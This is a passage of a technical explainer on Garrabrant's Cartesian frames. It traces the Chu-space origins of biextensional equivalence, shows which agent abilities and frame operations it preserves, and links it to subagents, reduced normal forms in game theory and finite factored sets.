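The two halves had been known for more than twenty years when the question came up. In *The Separated Extensional Chu Category*, Michael Barr (1998) proved that "separated" Chu spaces, those without duplicate rows, have a reflector, and that "extensional" ones, those without duplicate columns, have a coreflector. Barr's setting is much more general than Garrabrant's, since the rows and columns can form structured objects such as vector spaces, and there the order of the two steps can matter. Barr gives an example with spaces of infinite sequences in which the counterpart of merging rows first and columns second gives a different result from the reverse order. This cannot happen with Cartesian frames, whose rows and columns form plain sets.

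Chu spaces are named after P.-H. Chu, whose master's thesis described the construction. An extract appeared as an appendix to a 1979 book by Barr, who recalls that the idea seemed "too-simple-to-be-interesting" at the time. Researchers later used it in theoretical computer science, in the study of duality, and to build models of linear logic, in which a proof cannot freely reuse or discard its premises.

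Barr (1999), in *Separability of tensor in Chu categories of vector spaces*, explains that the word "spaces" is used because in concrete examples the columns work like a topology on the rows. For instance, a topological space gives a matrix with a row for each point, a column for each open set, and an entry of 1 if the point lies in the set and 0 if it doesn't. Two rows are identical when their points lie in exactly the same open sets.

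The terms "biextensional" and "biextensional collapse" go back at least to 1999, ten years before Abramsky used them. *Full completeness of the multiplicative linear logic of Chu spaces*, by Devarajan, Hughes and colleagues, defines both as Garrabrant later did, and its maps between Chu spaces satisfy the same equation as his morphisms. The paper uses matrices of zeros and ones, and shows that the proofs in a fragment of linear logic correspond one to one to certain families of these maps. Vaughan Pratt, a coauthor, had been applying Chu spaces to computer science since the early 1990s. In that work, the rows represent events in a system of concurrent processes, and the columns represent the system's states.

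## What the equivalence preserves, what it discards and how the theory uses it

Merging duplicates is safe in Garrabrant's theory only if no definition depends on how many copies of a row or column a frame contains. The main ones to check define what an agent can bring about and what it can respond to.

### Ensuring, controlling and observing

Let S be a set of possible worlds, such as the worlds where the agent has an umbrella. An agent can ensure S if some row of its frame lies entirely in S, and it can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S. It controls S if it can do both. In the first umbrella frame, the agent can ensure that it has an umbrella by choosing the row (ur, us) and prevent this by choosing the row (nr, ns), so it controls whether it has one. Adding the meteor column removes this control. Every row then contains m, so the agent can't prevent any set that includes m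 or ensure any set that leaves it out.

What an agent can observe depends on its conditional policies. An agent can observe S if, for any two rows a₀ and a₁, it has a row a that matches a₀ in every column where a gives a world in S and matches a₁ in every other column. The agent who looks outside can observe rain. For example, its row "umbrella only if it rains" combines "umbrella" and "no umbrella". The agent who decides without looking cannot observe rain because it has no such row.

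In a frame with at least one column, an agent can't both control and observe the same set. If it controls S, then in any column some row a₀ gives a world outside S and some row a₁ gives a world inside S. To observe S as well, the agent would need a row that carries out the policy "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁". If that row's entry in the column were in S, it would have to equal a₀'s entry, which is outside S, and if it were outside S, it would have to equal a₁'s entry, which is inside S. So no such row exists.

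Duplicate rows and columns don't change what the agent can ensure, prevent, control or observe, because the definitions of these abilities compare only the worlds in the matrix. A copied row lets the agent ensure or prevent nothing new, and a pair of rows that includes the copy needs the same conditional policy as the pair with the original. A copied column repeats a condition that each row already meets or fails. Equivalent frames therefore give the agent the same abilities.

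Morphisms in both directions are enough to guarantee that the agents of two frames can ensure and control the same sets. If a row a of C ensures S and (g, h) is a morphism from C to D, then g(a) ensures S in D, because every entry of g(a) is also an entry of a. The agents of the handshake frame and the one-entry frame can therefore control the same sets, but they differ in what they can observe. An agent with one row can observe every set, because it only ever has to combine that row with itself. The handshake agent can't observe whether w₁ occurs, because column 2 contains w₀ in one row and w₁ in the other.

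### Operations on frames

Garrabrant also checks that the theory's operations give equivalent results on equivalent frames. Transposing a frame, which swaps agent and environment, turns duplicate rows into duplicate columns and vice versa. The sum of two frames lets the agent choose which of them to play, and the product lets the environment choose. In a product, each row is a pair of rows, one from each frame, because the agent must be ready for either choice. If two rows of one frame are duplicates, pairing each with the same row of the other frame gives duplicate rows in the product.

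The product gives another definition of observing. An agent can observe S exactly when its frame is equivalent to a product of two frames, one with all its worlds in S and the other with all its worlds outside S. The frame of the agent who looks outside is the product of a rain frame, with rows (ur) and (nr), and a sun frame, with rows (us) and (ns). Isomorphism would be too strict for this definition, because adding a copy of one of the agent's four rows would give it five, and no suitable product has five rows.

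Committing to S means keeping only the rows that lie entirely in S. A copy of a row lies in S exactly when the original does, so committing keeps both or removes both. A copied column adds no new world to any row, so it doesn't affect which rows are kept, and it is still a copy afterwards. Committing C to S therefore gives the same frame as committing Ĉ to S, apart from extra copies.

This argument fails if the agent commits by naming rows instead of worlds. Suppose an agent with a separate row for carrying an umbrella in each hand promises not to use the left-hand row. It can still carry the umbrella in its right hand. In the equivalent frame with a single umbrella row, an agent that gives up that row can't carry the umbrella at all. Garrabrant and colleagues define committing by a set of rows and remark that it is well defined up to equivalence. The remark is correct only if the worlds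 determine which rows to keep, as in the version Garrabrant proves in his original sequence.

Externalizing moves part of the agent's choice into the environment. In an example from Rohin Shah's summary of the sequence, Alice decides whether to cook or eat out, then picks a recipe or restaurant. With two recipes, p and q, and two restaurants, r and s, her frame has four rows and one column. If the environment makes the first decision, Alice needs a plan for each case.

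| | cook | eat out |
|---|---|---|
| p or r | p | r |
| p or s | p | s |
| q or r | q | r |
| q or s | q | s |

If Alice's original frame had two copies of the row for p, she would have six plans instead of four, but the two extra plans would be copies.

The tensor, which joins two agents into a team whose rows are pairs of options, also preserves the equivalence. However, sums and tensors can include columns that make no sense in the situation. Garrabrant (2020) illustrates this in *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors* with a prisoner's dilemma whose entries are Alice's payoffs. The frame is (2, 0) if Alice is committed to cooperating and (3, 1) if she is committed to defecting. The sum of these two frames has four columns.

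| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Alice defects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Bob can't see Alice's move, so the last two columns don't belong. A sub-sum deletes some columns of the sum, but each original agent's rows, taken alone, must still form a frame equivalent to that agent's original frame. Of the sixteen possible sets of columns to keep, seven meet this condition. If the condition required isomorphism instead of equivalence, only two would meet it. Even the full sum would fail, because its top row (2, 0, 2, 0) is not isomorphic to (2, 0).

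### Subagents

The definition of a subagent also uses the equivalence. Garrabrant uses "subagent" both for a member of a team and for an agent that has made a commitment. In both cases, the subagent's choice helps determine which option the larger agent takes.

Let D = (B, F, ⋆) be the larger agent's frame, and let Z = (Y, X, ⋄) be a frame over B, so each entry of Z is a row of D. Combining them gives a frame with rows y in Y, columns (x, f) with x in X and f in F, and entries (y⋄x)⋆f. C is a subagent of D, written C ◃ D, if C is equivalent to such a frame for some Z.

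*Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors* includes an example with two players who each have a button that destroys the Earth. World 0 is destruction and world 1 is survival. The team's frame D has one column and a row for each of the four combinations of pressing and not pressing. Only the row where neither presses gives 1. A second frame, Z, has the first player's two options as rows and the other player's two as columns, so each entry is one of the team's four options. Combining Z with D gives the first player's frame.

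| | other player presses | other player doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| press | 0 | 0 |
| don't press | 0 | 1 |

For a commitment, Z has a single column, and each option that the agent keeps leads to itself.

Because the definition of subagency uses equivalence, replacing C or D by an equivalent frame never changes whether C ◃ D. If the definition instead required C to be isomorphic to the combined frame, subagency would depend on how many columns C has. For instance, if D has two columns, any finite combined frame has an even number of columns, so no frame with three columns could be a subagent of D.

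*Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, a later post in the sequence, treats commitments and team membership separately and proves that every case of subagency combines the two. The larger agent commits to some of its options, and the subagent is then a member of the committed agent, though either step can be trivial. In the post's example, a group of children chooses between baseball and football. If they choose football, the group has made a commitment, and Alice becomes a member of the football team.

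### Two agents that are subagents of each other

Equivalent frames are subagents of each other, but the converse fails. Suppose a group can choose cake (x) or pie (y), so its frame has two rows, (x) and (y). Alice leads the group and can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide.

| | Bob picks cake | Bob picks pie |
|---|---|---|
| cake | x | x |
| pie | y | y |
| let Bob decide | x | y |

Alice is a subagent of the group because she is a member of it. She can commit not to let Bob decide, which leaves the rows (x, x) and (y, y). The two columns are then identical, and merging them gives the group's frame. The group is therefore equivalent to Alice after a commitment, so it is also a subagent of Alice. But Alice's original frame is not equivalent to the group's, since neither has duplicate rows or columns and they have different sizes.

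The group and Alice also ensure, control and observe the same sets. Both can guarantee cake and both can guarantee pie, and neither can observe which dessert results. So two frames can match in all these abilities without being equivalent.

Garrabrant compares Alice's third row to a mixed strategy, which in game theory is a random choice among a player's other strategies. Bob acts as a random bit that the rest of the environment can't see. Garrabrant informally conjectures that two finite frames are subagents of each other exactly when adding and deleting something like mixed strategies can turn one into the other.

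He also gives a counterexample for infinite frames. The frame below has one column for each whole number from 0 upwards and two rows for each whole number from 1 upwards.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | z | x | z | … |
| y₁ | z | y | z | … |
| x₂ | z | z | x | … |
| y₂ | z | z | y | … |
| … | … | … | … | … |

If the agent commits not to take row x₁, column 1 contains a y but no x. No column of the original frame has a y without an x, so the new frame is not equivalent to the original. If the agent then gives up y₁ as well, column 1 contains only z and merges with column 0. The result is the original frame with its rows and columns renumbered. The original frame and the one without x₁ are therefore subagents of each other. But x₁ is not a mixture of other rows, because no other row has an x in column 1.

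### Observing whether a number is prime

An example in *Functors and Coarse Worlds* shows how coarsening can change what an agent can observe. An AI receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. Computing the answer makes the AI hot, and it can then answer correctly or incorrectly. It can also give a fixed answer without thinking, either staying cool or wasting energy and becoming hot. Each world records whether the number is prime (p) or not (n), whether the answer is right (r) or wrong (w), and whether the AI is hot (h) or cool (c).

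| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| compute, answer correctly | prh | nrh |
| compute, answer incorrectly | pwh | nwh |
| say "prime" | prc | nwc |
| say "not prime" | pwc | nrc |
| waste energy, say "prime" | prh | nwh |
| waste energy, say "not prime" | pwh | nrh |

The AI can't observe whether the number is prime. To do so, it would need a row that matches the cool "prime" row if the number is prime and the cool "not prime" row if it isn't. That row would be (prc, nrc), but the AI can't be right in both cases without computing and becoming hot.

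If we now drop the last letter of every world, the two wasteful rows become copies of the two cool ones, leaving four distinct rows. These four contain every combination of right and wrong answers, so the AI can observe whether the number is prime. It already has this ability in the coarse frame with all six rows, so the change comes from the coarser worlds and not from merging duplicates.

Garrabrant explains that the agent differs internally between following a conditional policy and giving a fixed answer, and the coarse worlds leave out that difference. The heat is the only obstacle here. If the AI commits to being hot, four rows remain, and it can observe whether the number is prime even in the detailed worlds. Ignoring internal differences can therefore make an agent count as able to observe something it can't observe at a finer level. But if both levels can express a property and the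 agent can observe it in the detailed worlds, it can also observe it in the coarse ones.

### Probability and the reduced normal form

The equivalence discards the number of copies of each row and column, which matters to anyone who gives every column the same probability. In the one-row frame (x, y, y), for example, y has probability 2/3 if each column has probability 1/3. The frame collapses to (x, y), where equal probabilities give y only 1/2. Adding the probabilities of merged columns keeps y at 2/3. Frames themselves have no probabilities, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding them to future work. They would need probabilities to say that an agent maximises expected utility.

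Game theorists face the same issue with the reduced normal form, a table of a game that merges each player's duplicate strategies. Duplicates arise because a strategy specifies a choice for every point where the player might have to move, including points that the strategy itself rules out. Battigalli's *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form* (2026) gives an example in which merging duplicates changes the best choice. Player 1 can take a payoff of 2 or pass the move to player 2, who then chooses c or d and, after c, also chooses a or b. If player 1 passes, player 1 gets 7 when player 2 chooses c and then a, and nothing otherwise.

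Player 2 has four strategies: c.a, c.b, d.a and d.b. The last two are duplicates, because there is no second choice after d. If player 2 picks each of the four with probability 1/4, passing is worth 7/4 on average, so player 1 should take the 2. Merging the duplicates and giving each of the three remaining strategies probability 1/3 raises the value of passing to 7/3, so player 1 should pass. Adding the duplicates' probabilities instead gives d a probability of 1/2 and restores the value of 7/4. If the worlds were coarser and recorded only player 1's payoff, c.b and d would merge as well, and equal probabilities would make passing appear to be worth 7/2, which is even further from 7/4.

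In cognitive hierarchy models, the least sophisticated players choose at random and the others respond to players less sophisticated than themselves. Lin and Palfrey observed in 2024 that such a model can make different predictions for a game and for its reduced normal form. Experimenters who ask people to choose among reduced strategies may therefore draw the wrong conclusions if they use such a model to interpret the data. Battigalli shows that the difference depends only on how one models the random players.

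Other game theorists require that redundant strategies not affect a game's solutions. *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (Kohlberg and Mertens, 1986) lists "invariance" among three conditions that seem necessary for an equilibrium to be self-enforcing, and *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) uses axioms under which adding strategically irrelevant strategies or players doesn't change the solutions. Some of this work also removes strategies that are equivalent to mixtures of others. Biextensional equivalence removes less, since it keeps Alice's option to let Bob decide. The stronger reduction is closer to Garrabrant's conjecture about frames that are subagents of each other.

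The reduced normal form also loses some information about the order of moves. The reduced table would be the same if player 2 made one choice among c.a, c.b and d instead of two choices in a row. Garrabrant describes much of his project as trying to infer a game's sequential structure from its table, but up to biextensional equivalence, we can't infer from the table whether player 2 moved once or twice.

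### Reception and later work

Shah found the account of observation the most interesting part of the sequence. He left the general definition of a subagent out of his *Alignment Newsletter* summary because he found it too unintuitive. Another reader found a counterexample to a claim that Garrabrant had called trivial, and Garrabrant deleted the claim. A third, who was formalising the results in higher-order logic, asked whether allowing only finite frames would lose much. Garrabrant thought not, since he had mostly been imagining finite cases.

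By 2021 Garrabrant had moved on to finite factored sets, which model dependence and time without taking agency as basic. AXRP's podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) discusses how they relate to Cartesian frames. A factorisation describes each element of a set by several coordinates, and every combination of coordinates gives exactly one element. So if a frame has at least two rows and two columns, and every world in W appears in it exactly once, it is a factorisation of W with two coordinates, the row and the column.
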